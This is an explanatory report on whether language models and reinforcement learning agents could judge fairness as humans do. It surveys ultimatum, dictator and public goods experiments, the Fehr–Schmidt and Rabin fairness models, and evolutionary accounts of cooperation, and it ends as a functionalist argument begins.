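# Whether machines can judge fairness as humans do, and what evolved cooperation has to do with it

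## What fairness judgements are and how they are measured in people

A fairness judgement is an assessment that a share, an act or a procedure is fair or unfair. People make such judgements about wages, prices, inheritances and places in a queue, and they often give something up to act on them. Fehr and Schmidt's *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999) cites studies of firms that refuse to cut wages in a recession because managers fear that workers will find the cut unfair and lose morale. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have studied reactions to unfairness in small games with real money. Many researchers trace these reactions to the evolution of cooperation. Whether a machine could judge fairness as humans do depends partly on facts about machines and partly on what "as humans do" means.

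This report discusses two kinds of system, language models and reinforcement learning agents. A language model is a large network of adjustable numbers that computes a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next in a text. Developers train it on enormous amounts of human writing, gradually adjusting the numbers to make the words that actually came next more probable. They then usually train it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its replies, to act as an assistant. It plays a game by reading a written description and writing an answer. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a number called the reward after its actions. Over many rounds it adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its designers decide what to reward. They can reward an agent only for its own gains, or deduct something whenever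 its gains differ from its neighbour's. Developers also use reinforcement learning in the later training of language models, so the two kinds overlap. But a language model learns from a vast record of what people have written about fairness, which a typical reinforcement learning agent does not have.

### Four ways of being human-like

If someone divides ten dollars with a stranger and keeps eight, most people would call the split unfair. A machine matches their verdict if it also classifies the split as unfair.

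A machine matches people in sensitivity if its answer changes when theirs does. If the person who kept eight had done four fifths of the work, many people will change their answer and call the split fair. A machine that still calls it unfair matched the human answer in the first case but did not respond to the new information as those people did.

Match in process concerns how a judgement is reached. A person might compare the two amounts and resent the gap. A machine might also compare the amounts, or it might produce the word "unfair" because that word often follows descriptions of eight–two splits in its training text. Its answer to this one case would not show which it had done.

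A machine's fairness judgements match people's in origin if they developed through a similar history. Suppose people dislike small shares because their ancestors did badly when they accepted them. A population of agents that began indifferent to the size of their shares, and came to refuse small ones under similar pressure, would then match people in origin. A language model that learned the same refusal from human text would not, even if its answers were good.

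Almost any combination of these four can be present without the others, and the games below bear mainly on verdict and sensitivity. Experimenters record what people do with money in these games and infer the rest from that.

### Judging an offer and acting on it

Most experiments measure people's choices, and researchers infer verdicts about fairness from them. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer; if the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Someone may think an offer is outrageous and take the money anyway, and stimulation of one part of the brain has made people accept offers that they still rate as unfair.

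People may accept a split they judge unfair when the sum is large. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, expects most people to reject a 90–10 split of one dollar but the vast majority to accept the same split of ten million dollars. Rejecting the offer costs ten cents in the first case and a million dollars in the second. Nobody has run the ten-million-dollar experiment, but rejections do become rarer as the sums in real experiments grow.

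Competition can have the same effect at small stakes. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rulliere in which one proposer faced several responders at once, and a random draw picked one of those who accepted. By the fifth round, the lowest offer responders would accept averaged less than 5% of the sum, and 71% of them had set their minimum at zero. This was a single study with few independent observations, but the reasoning behind the result is persuasive. A responder who refuses while someone else accepts gets nothing and doesn't stop the proposer from keeping the rest. Responders could therefore have set low minimums without coming to think tiny offers were fair.

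Offers are ambiguous too, since a proposer who offers half may care about fairness or may only fear rejection. Asking a machine "Is this offer fair?" and asking it "Do you accept it?" are therefore separate measurements, and a match with human answers on one does not imply a match on the other.

### The games and what people do in them

The ultimatum game has the best-documented human baseline. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offer about 40% of the sum on average and that responders reject about 16% of offers. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it.

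The 16% is the share of rejections among the offers that proposers actually made, and most of those were generous. In a set of studies that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, with 875 observations, 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. People often reject low offers, so a machine that rejected 16% of offers at random would match the average without responding to offers as people do. It is more useful to compare the rejection rates of machines and people at each size of offer.

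Average offers also vary widely between groups. Oosterbeek and colleagues mention a mean of 26% among 21 participants in Peru and 51% among 11 in Japan, so a machine's average offer could be far from the overall human average of 40% and still fall within the range of human groups. Of their 75 results, 28 come from the United States, and 64% come from groups made up mainly of economics or business students. When responders must state in advance which offers they would take, proposers offer more and responders accept less often. Anyone who compares a machine with "the human baseline" therefore has to specify which people were tested and under which version of the rules.

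A rejection in this game could have at least three motives. The responder may dislike having less than the proposer (disadvantageous inequity aversion), may want to return a harm (reciprocity), or may want to penalise a breach of a norm (sanction). The standard game cannot separate these motives, but a variant in which a random device sets the split can partly do so. The responder then has nobody to repay or penalise, so any remaining rejections suggest a dislike of the inequality itself.

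In the dictator game, one player decides how much to give and the other cannot refuse. The giver has no rejection to fear and, because the receiver has done nothing, no favour to repay. The remaining motives are generosity or a dislike of having more than the other player, which economists call advantageous inequity aversion. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) reports figures from a meta-analysis by Engel (2011), which found that 64% of dictators give something and that giving averages 28.3% of the sum. Compared with the 40% offered in the ultimatum game, this suggests that people make roughly a quarter to a third of the typical ultimatum offer to avoid rejection. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different studies.

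Giving in dictator games also depends on what options the dictator has. In some versions the dictator may take money from the receiver as well as give it. When John List ran one such version, only about 10% of dictators gave anything and about 40% took everything they could. Engel's analysis found no significant effect of this option. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the same data in 2014. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, they found Engel's analysis robust except that the option to take does have a significant effect. Part of what looks like a preference for equal shares may be reluctance to choose the least generous option available.

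In the third-party punishment game, an observer watches a dictator divide a sum and may pay to reduce the dictator's earnings, for example by spending one dollar to remove three. This is the best of the four games for isolating sanction because the observer has no loss of her own to avenge. But if the dictator ends up richer than the observer, she may pay partly because she dislikes having less than he does. Experimenters can remove this confound by giving the observer more money than the dictator could keep.

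The public goods game is played in groups rather than pairs. Suppose four players have ten dollars each, and the experimenter doubles whatever they put into a common pool and divides it equally among them. Each dollar a player contributes brings the group two dollars but returns only fifty cents to her. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing, but if all four do this, they each finish with ten dollars instead of the twenty they would have had by contributing everything. Rabin cites a survey of one-shot experiments by Dawes and Thaler, who put contributions at 40% to 60% of the level that would be best for the group. He adds that people's willingness to contribute depends heavily on whether they think others are doing their share. The game therefore measures reciprocity well when players can see what others contributed before they choose again. Adding a stage in which players can punish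 others at a cost to themselves lets the game measure sanction too, and Fehr and Schmidt note that cooperation then holds up despite that cost. A single contribution, without either addition, is hard to interpret because it may come from generosity, from trust that others will give, or from a dislike of ending up ahead of those who did.

### A formula for disliking unequal shares

Fehr and Schmidt wanted one simple principle that would explain why people look fair in some of these games and selfish in others. They proposed that some people are purely selfish and that others lose satisfaction from any gap between their own payoff and someone else's. For two players, write x for my payoff and y for yours. My utility, meaning the quantity that my choices try to make as large as possible, is

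U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

With two players, only one of the two deductions can apply at a time. I lose α for every dollar you have more than I do, or β for every dollar I have more than you. With more players, the formula averages the gaps between me and each of the others. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no greater than α, so that being behind hurts at least as much as being ahead. They base the last assumption on a study in which people ranked pairs of incomes. For a given income of their own, subjects ranked equality well above outcomes where the other person earned more. They minded the gap less when they were the ones earning more.

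Now let a responder with α = 1 face an offer of s dollars out of ten. Accepting leaves her with s and the proposer with 10 − s, a gap of 10 − 2s to her disadvantage. Her utility from accepting is

s − α(10 − 2s) = (1 + 2α)s − 10α

and her utility from rejecting is zero, since both then have nothing and there is no gap. She accepts only if the first quantity is at least zero, that is, if s is at least 10α/(1 + 2α). With α = 1 this comes to 10/3, or about 3.33. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 4 = −1 to her, so she turns it down; an offer of 4 is worth 4 − 2 = 2, and she takes it. Other values of α give other thresholds:

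| α | Smallest acceptable offer out of 10 | What the proposer must lose for each dollar she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no amount is enough |
| 1/3 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/2 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4.44 | 1.25 |

However large α becomes, the threshold never reaches 5, which fits the fact that people practically always accept an equal split.

The other parameter, β, determines how much a dictator gives. A dictator who gives away g dollars, up to half of the ten, has utility 10(1 − β) + (2β − 1)g. This rises with g if β is above one half and falls if β is below it, so the formula predicts that a dictator gives either five dollars or nothing. Real dictators often give an amount in between. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge this and say that some people's dislike of being ahead must be non-linear.

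Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked raised a more general objection in 2010. Pure self-interest is the special case in which α and β are both zero, they argued, so a model with two free parameters is bound to fit at least as well once the researcher has seen the data. Some later estimates also put β above α, contrary to the original assumption. Fehr and Schmidt describe their aim as a simple and tractable theory with quantitative predictions that others could test, and the model has done well by that more modest standard. It can also be programmed in a few lines of code. With α set to 1, the program will reject every offer below 3.33 and match the verdicts of a fair number of people, without doing anything that most of us would call judging.

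### What the formula leaves out

Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only payoffs. They use equal payoffs as the reference point because laboratory subjects enter as equals, know nothing about one another and are assigned roles at random. These conditions seldom hold outside the laboratory.

Contribution is the most obvious omission. Equality gives everyone the same share, while equity gives shares in proportion to what each put in. Suppose two people earn ten dollars together and one of them did three quarters of the work. Equality would give them five each, and equity 7.50 and 2.50. A person with α = 1 who did the smaller part would, under the formula, value her proportional share at 2.50 − 5 = −2.50 and would destroy the whole ten dollars to avoid it. Many people in her place would think 2.50 about right. In another of List's experiments the players first had to earn their money by stuffing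 envelopes, and more than two thirds of them then neither gave nor took a cent. (The name is a little unfortunate: in this literature "inequity aversion" means dislike of unequal outcomes, whether or not they are proportional to work.)

The formula also leaves out need. If the receiver has to buy medicine tonight and the dictator is well off, both may think it fair for the dictator to keep four dollars and give six, but the formula counts only the dictator's two-dollar disadvantage. It also ignores procedure. If two friends have one concert ticket between them, the formula assigns the same utility to the one who goes without whether they tossed a coin for it or the other grabbed it, because the resulting inequality is the same.

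The model is also self-centred, in that people mind gaps between themselves and others but not gaps among the others. Suppose an observer with ten dollars sees a dictator keep eight dollars and give away two. If she pays one dollar to take three from the dictator, she is poorer and further ahead of him than before, and her total utility falls for any permitted value of β. An observer who punishes anyway has a motive that the formula leaves out.

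A cleaner test changes the description of a game but keeps the final payoffs fixed. In the loss version of the dictator game, both players start with ten dollars and the dictator divides a loss of ten between them. A dictator who bears two dollars of the loss ends with eight and the receiver with two, as if the dictator had kept eight dollars of a ten-dollar gain. A formula based only on final payoffs predicts the same behaviour in both versions. Cochard and Flage combined 33 studies of shared losses, with 6,951 observations, and found that dictators leave significantly more to the receiver when splitting a loss, though the effect is small. Responders in the loss version of the ultimatum game also demand significantly more. To account for these results, the two economists add two parameters to the formula, one for the extra weight of losses and one for a stronger dislike of inequality when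 a loss is shared.

Equality is not the only thing people want from an outcome. Fehr and Schmidt (2006), in a handbook survey of the field, discuss equality versus efficiency and revenge versus the wish to reduce inequity as separate problems. Revenge and the wish to reduce inequity are hard to tell apart in the ultimatum game, because rejecting an offer both hurts the proposer and closes the gap in payoffs.

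### Rabin's model of intentions

Rabin started from the idea that people will make sacrifices to help those who are being kind and to punish those who are being unkind, and that both motives affect behaviour more when the sacrifice is smaller. To put this into a formula, he measured the kindness of a person's choice against the alternatives they had.

One way to measure your kindness to me starts with the equitable payoff, which is the midpoint between the best and worst payoffs you could have given me without wasting money. Your kindness is what you actually give me minus this midpoint, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs you could have given me. Suppose I will accept whatever you propose, and you propose eight for yourself and two for me. If your only other option was an even split, I could have had 2 or 5, so the midpoint is 3.5 and your kindness is (2 − 3.5)/3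 = −0.5. If your only other option was to keep all ten, I could have had 0 or 2, so the midpoint is 1 and your kindness is (2 − 1)/2 = +0.5. The Fehr–Schmidt formula does not distinguish between these two offers because the payoffs are the same. Experiments that vary the proposer's options in this way find that this kind of reciprocity influences what responders do.

Each player then cares about money plus a second term. The part of that term that can change my choice is how kind I believe you are being to me, multiplied by how kind I am to you. If I think you are being kind, I raise this product by being kind in return, and if I think you are being unkind, I raise it by being unkind. Because money is still part of the sum, large stakes can outweigh the second term.

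Beliefs matter because the kindness of an action depends on what the person thought they were doing. Rabin's example is a couple choosing between the opera and a boxing match. He prefers opera, she prefers boxing, and an evening apart is worth nothing to either of them. Suppose he expects her to go to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him there too, he has no reason to resent her choice, which is good for both of them, and he goes to the boxing. If he thinks she expects him to be at the opera, he believes she is giving up her own evening to spoil his, and he may be angry enough to go to the opera alone. Her action is the same in both cases, so payoffs that depend only on who goes where could not make him strictly prefer boxing in the first case and opera in the second.

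Rabin's model is more realistic but harder to use. Fehr and Schmidt deliberately left intentions out because, they say, games with beliefs in the payoffs are much harder to analyse. They also point out that Rabin's model covers only two-person games, so it cannot handle markets or group public goods. A system needs two amounts of money to apply the Fehr–Schmidt formula, but to apply Rabin's it also needs the other player's options and an estimate of what that player expected. Rabin still derives his equitable payoff from the range of possible payoffs, so his model, like Fehr and Schmidt's, does not account for who did the work, who needs the money or how the decision came about.

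## How cooperation could have produced a sense of fairness

Fehr and Schmidt's formula and Rabin's describe what people seem to want from a division, but not why they want it. A responder who rejects two dollars out of ten gets nothing. If our ancestors had only ever lost food and help through such refusals, natural selection should have removed the habit. Researchers use evolutionary models of fairness to look for a benefit that outweighed these losses.

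In a typical model, simulated agents play a cooperation game over many generations. Each agent follows a simple rule, such as "offer 30% and accept anything above 10%". Agents that earn more leave more copies of their rules, with small random changes, and the modeller observes which rules spread. The copying can represent either genetic inheritance or people imitating successful neighbours, so these models cannot show whether human fairness is innate or learned.

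A rule can spread because it benefits those who follow it, even if none of them follow it for that reason. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* (Cosmides, Andres Guzman and Tooby, 2019) illustrates this with maternal love. Ancestral mothers who loved their children had more surviving children than those who neglected them, but a mother who feeds her child is not trying to spread her genes. Fairness could likewise have benefited our ancestors even if people today are fair without thinking about what they will gain.

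The models disagree about what the benefit was. *On the evolutionary origins of equity* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2017) proposes a way to compare them. Most earlier models tried to explain behaviour in the ultimatum game, where the fair division is half each, but a model of human fairness should also produce proportional shares, or equity, when contributions differ.

### Choosing and leaving partners

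Baumard, André and Sperber argued in *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013) that fairness evolved because people could choose whom to work with. People lost partners if they took too much, and gained little from the partners they had if they gave too much away.

A simplified calculation shows why this can lead to equal shares. Suppose two strangers meet and can produce something together. A coin toss decides which of them sets the split, and the other can accept it or walk away and look for someone else. Write r for the share that dividers usually offer and c for the cost of looking, both as fractions of the total. In her next encounter, the person who walks away is equally likely to set the split, and keep 1 − r, or to receive r. Walking away is therefore worth

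½(1 − r) + ½r − c = ½ − c

She should refuse anything below ½ − c, whatever the usual offer is, so a divider who wants a partner has to offer that much but no more. If she loses nothing by looking for someone else, they split evenly. If she loses the equivalent of a fifth of the total, the offer falls to 30%, and if she loses half or more, the divider can keep everything. The argument assumes that the roles are interchangeable, so that someone who walks away has a fair chance of being the divider next time.

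Debove and colleagues extended the reasoning to people who contribute different amounts. Suppose low producers make one unit of food in a given time, high producers make two, and a pair's output is the sum. Two high producers would make four units, an average of two each, so a high producer has no reason to join a low producer for less than two of their three units. The low producer could get one unit by working with another low producer, so won't accept less than one. These minimums add up to all three units, so the high producer gets two and the low producer gets one, in proportion to what they contributed.

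To test this, they simulated a population of 500 agents. Agents were randomly assigned at birth to be high or low producers, so they did not inherit productivity. Each agent inherited eight numbers. Four set the share it would give as divider, one for each combination of its own productivity and its partner's, and the other four set the smallest share it would accept. When two unattached agents met, the program picked one as divider. The other knew what that agent would give and either accepted or went back to looking for a partner. Pairs that formed kept producing until they separated at random, after 100 units of time on average in a life of 500. At the end of each generation, agents left offspring in proportion to the resources they had gathered.

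The simulations started with agents who gave nothing and accepted anything. The researchers varied how often unattached agents met. At one extreme, an agent could expect to wait longer than a lifetime for its next encounter, and at the other, less than one unit of time. When new partners were easy to find, shares rose over the generations and settled at these values:

| Receiver | Divider | Joint output | Receiver's share |
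|---|---|---|---|
| High producer | Low producer | 3 | 66% |
| Low producer | High producer | 3 | 33% |
| High producer | High producer | 4 | 50% |
| Low producer | Low producer | 2 | 50% |

When partners were hard to find, the shares that dividers offered stayed very low, whatever each partner had contributed. Low producers who happened to be dividers kept most of the output, although they had produced less of it than their partners.

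Eight inherited numbers can cover two levels of productivity but not a continuous range. In further simulations, productivity could take any value between one and two, and each agent had two small neural networks, one to set offers and one to set demands. Each network took the agent's own productivity and its partner's as inputs and passed them through five intermediate units to produce a share. The connection strengths started out random and evolved by selection. After 8,000 generations, the average demand of 15,000 agents from 30 runs was proportional to the agent's contribution, even for combinations of productivity that an agent had never met. Simulations that measured contribution by time spent working instead of productivity also produced proportional shares.

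These networks had no information about outside options. They responded only to contributions, because contributions had been a good guide to outside options throughout their evolution. Debove and colleagues think that, in a similar way, bargaining in our evolutionary past led natural selection to favor a genuine preference for proportional shares. Someone with this preference could think that a hard worker deserves more even if the worker has nowhere else to go. The same preference can also produce equal sharing, depending on how people interpret the situation. Someone who expects pay for every extra hour at the office may not keep track of who does more work on a camping trip.

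Partner choice passes the test of equity most clearly, but the exact two-thirds share depends on the assumption that a mixed pair makes three units. If the pair made four, the high producer would still need two and the low producer one, and this calculation would not determine who gets the fourth. The simulated agents also knew every potential partner's generosity perfectly and moved through a population without camps or families. Debove and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits. Gossip can be wrong, and a family member is hard to replace, so real partner choice was probably less free than the simulated version that produced exact proportionality.

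### A reputation for refusing

Nowak, Page and Sigmund, in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (2000), studied agents who cannot choose their partners. Each agent has an offer it makes as proposer and a minimum it accepts as responder. If proposers know nothing about the responders they meet, an agent who refuses low offers earns less than one who takes them, so minimum demands fall over generations. Once responders will accept very little, the proposers who offer least earn most, and offers fall too.

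Fair division evolved when proposers had some chance of learning which offers a responder had accepted before. An agent who is known to have taken one dollar out of ten can expect to be offered one dollar again. If she refuses the offer, she loses a dollar now, but she gains overall if the next proposer hears of her refusal and offers four.

Debove's agents also rely on reputation, but there the receiver knows how generous the divider is, whereas in the model of Nowak and his colleagues the divider knows how demanding the receiver is. Partner choice would therefore favour wanting to give the right amount, while a reputation for refusing would favour resenting low offers, especially when others might find out about them. People who reject low offers in anonymous one-off experiments would be following a rule that benefited people when refusals usually became known.

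This model explains refusals well but doesn't address equity. Neither player produces the sum to be divided, so neither has contributed more than the other. A more productive responder might build a reputation for demanding more than half, but someone would have to add production to the model to find out.

### Punishment and competition between groups

Pairs can stay cooperative without punishment if partners can leave. Cooperation is harder to maintain in larger groups, because anyone who leaves to escape one free rider also leaves everyone who was doing their share. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Punishment* (2003), Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson asked how a willingness to punish free riders could survive in such groups when punishing them leaves the punisher worse off.

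Their answer starts from the fact that punishing, unlike contributing, costs less when there are fewer free riders. In a group of twenty where contributing costs five dollars and punishing one free rider costs one dollar, a contributor pays five dollars however many free riders there are. Someone who also punishes pays ten dollars more if there are ten free riders, one dollar more if there is one, and nothing more if there are none. Once punishment has made free riding rare, punishers do almost as well as contributors who don't punish. Selection against punishers within the group is then weak, and a fairly modest advantage of cooperative groups over uncooperative ones can outweigh it.

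In this model, people evolve a readiness to punish anyone who breaks the group's rule. That rule is to contribute, but the same argument would apply if the rule were to share equally, to claim no more than one's work deserved, or to give the chief the best meat. The model explains why people enforce norms even when doing so leaves them worse off, but not why so many of those norms concern fair shares.

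Hetzer and Sornette (2013), in *The Co-Evolution of Fairness Preferences and Costly Punishment*, tried to find out which preference motivates costly punishment. Their agents play a public goods game in groups of four. After seeing what everyone contributed, each agent may spend money to punish members who contributed less than it did. Each unit spent takes three from the member punished. An agent spends a fraction k of the difference between the two contributions. If k is one quarter and I contributed eight units more than you, I spend two units and you lose six.

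Agents in the model make small random changes to their contribution and to k only when their preferences make them dissatisfied with their situation. Hetzer and Sornette compared selfish agents, who change when they earn less than in the previous round, with six kinds of agent who compare themselves with others. Some of these minded any difference in earnings, and others minded a mismatch between earnings and contributions. One kind changed only if it had contributed at least as much as the others' average and earned no more than their average. Hetzer and Sornette call this "disadvantageous inequity aversion", but it is narrower than what Fehr and Schmidt mean by the phrase, because a gap in earnings alone isn't enough to cause it.

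In populations where every agent had the same preference, only this preference led to a stable level of punishment that matched human data. Selfish agents punished too little. The remaining kinds punished too much or, in some versions, punished too little or never settled at a stable level. Hetzer and Sornette then let this preference compete with each of the other six in turn, starting from populations in which no agent had it, and it took over every time. Agents with this preference changed their behaviour less erratically, kept more wealth and lived longer.

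Their companion paper, *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment in Public Good Games* (2013), gives a mathematical account of why selfish agents get stuck. Suppose everyone in a group of four contributes the same, and one member then holds back a single unit. She keeps that unit, but each of the other three spends k to punish her and removes 3k, so she loses 9k altogether. The pool shrinks equally for everyone, which makes no difference to their relative positions. She is better off by 1 − 9k, while each of the others is worse off by k, so compared with them she gains

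(1 − 9k) + k = 1 − 8k

An agent gains by holding back if k is below one eighth and loses by it if k is above one eighth. With selfish agents, k never rises above one eighth. It does with agents who mind earning less than others who contribute the same amount. If each of these agents expects about half of the others to contribute more than she does, the calculated value of k is one quarter, which is also the median in three experiments with students in Zurich and Boston.

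The match is striking, but all three experiments used groups of four and punishment that removes about three units for each unit spent. The theory predicts less punishment in larger groups (one eighth in groups of eight), and Hetzer and Sornette say that new experiments are needed to check such predictions. Some of the result also follows from assumptions they built into the model. Their agents can punish only those who contributed less, although real people sometimes punish generous contributors. Fitness also depends on how an agent does relative to its own group. An agent that spends one unit to remove three from one of its three companions lowers their average by one unit, the same amount it spent, so punishing does not set it back in the comparison that decides which agents reproduce.

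The model partly accounts for equity, because its agents care about how much they contribute. But they compare their contributions and earnings only with the average, so an agent who contributed twice as much as the others and earned 1% more would be content. The model explains why people complain when they work harder and get less, but not why twice the work should earn twice the pay.

### Fairness as a convention

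Binmore, who joined Shaked in criticising Fehr and Schmidt's formula, has his own evolutionary theory. *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (Binmore, 2006) begins with the folk theorem, a result about repeated games. If people expect to keep dealing with one another and care enough about the future, they can sustain almost any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than if cooperation broke down. The arrangement needs no outside enforcement, because anyone who cheats loses the benefits of future cooperation. It is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can do better by changing their own behaviour while the others keep to theirs.

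But repeated games have far too many equilibria. If Rabin's couple had to choose an outing every evening, they could always go to the opera, always go to the boxing, or alternate. Each pattern is stable once both expect it. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, compares the choice to driving on the left or the right, where everyone choosing the same side matters much more than which side they choose. He thinks fairness evolved as a way of choosing among equilibria without a fight or a leader.

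Binmore traces the method to food sharing. Two foragers who may each come home with plenty or with nothing can insure each other by agreeing on how to share. Neither knows in advance who will be lucky, so each has reason to consider how the agreement treats the unlucky one. Binmore sees this as the beginnings of John Rawls's "original position", a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. But the forager only has to imagine herself on a bad day, while Rawls asks people to imagine being somebody else. Binmore suggests that people first did this within families, because relatives already gave weight to one another's welfare, and later extended the habit to strangers.

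The result is a rule for dividing the gains from cooperation. If Adam gains g₁ and Eve gains g₂ compared with having no agreement, the division is fair when

g₁ / w₁ = g₂ / w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are weights that express how much each person counts in the situation. If they have twelve units to share and the weights are equal, each gets six. If Adam's weight is twice Eve's, he gets eight and she gets four.

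Binmore thinks that the rule itself evolved and that culture supplies the weights for dealings with strangers, much as people share a capacity for language but speak different languages. His theory therefore allows for equity without fully explaining it, because shares are proportional to contribution only if a society sets the weights by contribution. The same formula would fit a society that set them by rank. He does make the testable prediction that fairness norms everywhere should respond in the same direction to changes in need, ability, effort and status, even if the amounts differ.

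The economist Robert Sugden, in a comment published with Binmore's lecture, doubts that people judge fairness by imagining what they would have agreed to without knowing which position they would occupy. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the one who arrived first usually goes first. Drivers follow this rule because they expect others to, and they resent those who break it for the same reason. Such a rule may have spread only because it was easy to learn and to apply in new places. Binmore replied that fairness norms have a special structure that Rawls had identified, though he conceded that his method was speculative. Sugden's account is simpler and fits the crossroads better, but it explains less well why people sometimes condemn a rule that everyone follows.

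Brian Skyrms also treats fairness norms as conventions like any other. In *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996), he studied a game in which two players each demand a share of a cake and get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole. Suppose players can demand a third, a half or two thirds. If almost everyone demands half, anyone who demands two thirds gets nothing and anyone who demands a third gets less than the rest, so equal division is stable. But a population in which half the players demand a third and the other half demand two thirds is also stable. Both groups average a third of a cake, while a newcomer who demands half succeeds only against players who demand a third, and so averages a quarter. Skyrms found that populations reached equal division from most but not all starting points. Because the players are identical, the game, like Nowak and his colleagues' model,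 can explain equality but not equity, which reflects differences in contribution.

### Reasoning about exchange and cheats

The models so far mostly explain preferences about shares. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, have concentrated on how people reason when they exchange favours. They start from the premise that unconditional kindness cannot survive among strangers. Suppose helping takes one unit from the helper and gives the other person three, and half of a population always helps while the other half never does. Over a hundred random encounters in which each agent can help and receive help, a helper receives 150 units and gives up 100, while a non-helper receives 150 and gives up nothing. Non-helpers are always ahead by the amount helpers give up, however common helpers are, so helpers eventually disappear.

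Helping can survive if it is conditional. An agent that stops helping those who don't help back loses to each of them only once, and keeps gaining from others like itself. To do this, it has to recognise individuals, remember what they did and detect cheats. Cosmides and colleagues define a cheat as someone who deliberately takes a benefit without meeting the requirement attached to it. A hunter who fails to repay a meal because he caught nothing is not a cheat, and dropping him as a partner would be a mistake.

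Cosmides and Tooby argue that ordinary logic isn't suited to reasoning about exchange. Suppose Ana tells Bea, "If you babysit my son, I will give you a sack of avocados." Bea agrees, and Ana hands over the avocados first. People see at once that Bea now has to babysit, although in logic "if P then Q" does not imply "if Q then P". A general rule that allowed this reversal for all rights and duties would give wrong answers in other cases. American citizens have a right to a jury trial, but someone who gets a jury trial has no duty to become a citizen. Cosmides and Tooby conclude that people have specialised procedures for exchange, with concepts such as benefit, requirement and entitlement built in.

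Their best-known evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show A, K, 4 and 7. People must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, and most people get it wrong. But if the rule is "if you eat the meal, you must wash up", most people correctly check the person who ate and the person who didn't wash up. Cosmides also reversed such rules. Under "if you wash up, you may eat the meal", logic requires checking the person who washed up and the person who didn't eat. People still tended to check the person who ate and the person who hadn't washed up, which is how one would look for cheats.

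Critics accept that people do well on these puzzles but dispute the reason. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed in 1985 that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission, which would also cover rules that involve no exchange. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto argued in 1995 that people pick the cards that the wording makes relevant, and they created versions that involved no cheating but were still easy for people to solve. (Sperber later helped to develop the partner-choice account.) Cosmides and colleagues answer that people reason differently about exchange than about very similar rules, and that evidence from the brain also separates the two kinds of reasoning. The results with reversed rules are hard to explain as plain logic, but they are less decisive against Cheng and Holyoak, since a learned pattern for permissions might lead people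 to check the same cards.

Even if the procedures exist, they detect broken bargains, not unfair ones. If Bea agrees to babysit for Ana for ten hours in return for one avocado and gets it, nobody has cheated, but many people would say that Ana had treated her unfairly. The social exchange hypothesis explains part of reciprocity, but not what makes the terms of an exchange fair.

Cosmides and colleagues separately propose that people's ideas of a fair distribution shift according to whether they attribute a shortage to bad luck or to lack of effort. They reason that pooling food insures people against shortages when finding it depends mainly on luck, but lets people who work little live off those who work hard when it depends mainly on effort. Their proposal predicts when people will lean towards equality and when towards equity, but unlike the partner-choice model, it doesn't predict exact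 shares.

The account by Cosmides and colleagues also conflicts with Binmore's idea of a single deep structure. They expect different systems for kin, exchange partners, mates and rivals, with no impartial standpoint that unites them. Suppose I could help my sister at a cost to myself. Full siblings share half their genes by descent, so selection should have inclined me to help when her benefit is more than twice my cost. My mother is equally related to both of us and should want me to help whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. My sister should expect help even when my cost is almost twice her benefit. When her benefit is between half my cost and twice my cost, no decision will seem right to all three of us.

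### What a machine would have to share with us

If partner choice, reputation or punishment produced human fairness, a machine would mainly need to share the social situation in which it arose. Others would have to be able to leave the machine for a better partner, learn how it had behaved or penalise it, and the consequences would have to affect which versions of the machine survived. Its internal machinery could be very simple. Each network in Debove and colleagues' simulations had only eight units, yet it came to demand shares proportional to contributions. Such an agent's demands would have arisen somewhat as ours did, but the agent receives each contribution as a number, whereas people have to work out who did what and whether it counts.

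On the accounts that treat fairness as a convention, a machine would need to share our conventions. For Sugden and Skyrms, it would be enough to know the local rule, follow it and expect others to do so. Binmore would also require the ability to compare positions from behind a veil of ignorance, using the weights that a particular society gives to its members. He sees no obstacle to this in principle, and remarks that human society runs in one of the ways a society of robots could run. However, he argues that proportional gains emerge when nobody outside the group can enforce agreements, and that reliable outside enforcement would instead favour maximising a weighted total of everyone's welfare. Machines whose operator can hold them to their agreements would have this outside enforcement, which our foraging ancestors lacked.

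If Cosmides and Tooby are right, a program that used general logic to identify every cheat would reach the same verdicts as people, but by a different process. To judge cheating as people do, it would need equivalents of people's specialised concepts of benefit, requirement and entitlement, and a procedure that searches for anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement. But if Sperber, Cara and Girotto are right, people catch cheats with the same abilities they use to understand any other sentence, and a machine would need nothing more specialised than those abilities.

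## The view that any agent with the same problem of cooperation could judge fairness

Brains play no part in most evolutionary models of fairness. The calculation that leads someone to refuse less than ½ − c applies to any agent that can leave one partner and look for another, whether a forager, a firm or a program. Functionalists about fairness take this idea further. In the philosophy of mind, functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects rather than by what it is made of. On this view, an octopus is in pain if it has a state that injury causes and that makes it protect the injured part, even though its brain is very different from ours.

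Applied to fairness, the argument runs as follows:

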